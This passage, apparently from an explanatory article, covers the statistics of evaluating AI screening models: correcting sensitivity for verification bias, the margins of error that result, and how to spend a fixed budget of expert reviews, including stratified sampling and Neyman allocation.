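In this formula, a is the number of diseased cases among the flagged cases that experts checked, b is the number among the unflagged cases they checked, and Se is the corrected sensitivity. The margin usually depends mostly on the smaller of a and b. For the note search, a is 90 and b is 2. With 3% of passages flagged, the margin is about 24 points. If the researchers had found 9,000 real concerns among the flagged passages instead of 90, it would still be over 23 points. Applying the first formula to the 92 concerns in the sample would wrongly give a margin of three points.

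Both formulas give only rough estimates when b is very small. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how much one patient can change the corrected sensitivity. In their example, 500 people have a scan, and 40 of the 400 with a normal result have a biopsy anyway. The corrected sensitivity is 57% if five of the 40 have cancer, 77% if two do, and 87% if one does.

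If experts find no disease among the screen-negative cases they check, the corrected sensitivity is always 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported this result without a confidence interval. One missed case among those checked would have reduced the estimate to 70%.

### Where to spend the experts' time

A team with a budget of 500 expert reviews could have several readers label each case, cover more cases with one reader each, or focus on cases the AI rejected. The best choice depends on what the team wants to know.

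One reader per case is usually best for finding out which of two AIs is more accurate. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved this for large label budgets, and it also held in nearly five billion smaller configurations that they checked by computer. Wrong labels shrink the measured difference between two AIs. If each reader is right 80% of the time, a single label preserves 60% of the true difference and a majority of three preserves 79%, or 1.32 times as much. Spending the same reviews on three times as many cases helps more, because it reduces random variation by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

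The result may not hold if label errors favour the worse AI, or if new cases are expensive. Passages from an archive cost almost nothing, but adding a patient with video-EEG monitoring or an autopsy costs far more than getting another expert opinion.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports similar evidence from predicting how a panel will label items in three collections of dialogue. The second additional vote on an item improved predictions only about a third as much as the first. In all 15 budgets tested, spreading a fixed number of votes over more items did better than concentrating them on fewer, and the advantage was statistically significant in 14.

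More cases don't help if the same reader makes the same kind of mistake in all of them. The neurologists in the Ceribell study, for example, differed greatly in how readily they diagnosed status epilepticus. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from nine to 20 in a collection of toxicity ratings. Wang and colleagues had two annotators, who each labelled 200 passages alone. If one was stricter than the other, labelling thousands more passages would not have corrected the difference.

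To measure one AI's sensitivity, the team mainly needs to find more of the cases it missed. The table compares four ways to allocate 500 reviews across the note archive, again assuming that the first model flags 3% of passages and has 78% sensitivity.

| Plan | Flagged passages checked | Rejected passages checked | Misses expected | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split as in the reconstruction | 139 | 361 | 2 | 24 points |
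| Mostly rejected passages | 26 | 474 | 3 | 21 points |
| The same, with two readers each | 13 | 237 | 1 | 30 points |
| Rejected passages sorted by suspicion | 26 | 474 | 13 | 14 points |

Moving reviews to the rejected passages helps only slightly, because one in 180 of those passages contains a cognitive concern. Reaching a margin of error of five percentage points this way would take nearly 9,000 reviews.

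The last plan does better because it concentrates checking where misses are most likely. It assumes that a second model can pick out the 5,000 of every 97,000 rejected passages most likely to contain a missed concern, and that these contain 80% of the missed concerns. Experts check 146 of those and 328 of the rest, and the researchers weight each group's results by the group's size. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend this method for social media companies, which need to estimate what share of rare illegal posts their filters catch. Their simulations showed that sampling by a classifier's output requires far fewer posts to be reviewed, without biasing the estimate.

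The Neyman allocation rule sets the number of reviews for each group in proportion to w√[p(1−p)], where w is the group's share of all cases and p is its expected share of positives. The suspicious passages are 5% of the rejected ones but receive 31% of the reviews. The rule doesn't always favour the unusual group so strongly. In an example from *AB/BA analysis* (2022), which concerns speech-recognition software, two models disagree on 10% of recordings. The expected false-alarm rate is 20% in those recordings and 5% in the others, so only 17% of the reviews go to the disagreements.

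Experts still have to check some of the other passages, however suspicious the first group looks. Otherwise, as in discrepant resolution, the team would never find any concern that both models missed.

A second reader is still valuable for a few passages. Suppose an annotator wrongly labels one in 200 ordinary passages as a concern. Among the 361 rejected passages, that would add about two false misses to the two real ones, and the first model's estimated sensitivity would fall from 78% to 64%. A neurologist could correct this by rereading the four passages the annotator labeled as concerns. That check can only raise the estimate, because it can remove false misses but can't find real ones the annotator overlooked. The neurologist should therefore also reread a random sample of the rejected passages in which the annotator saw no concern.
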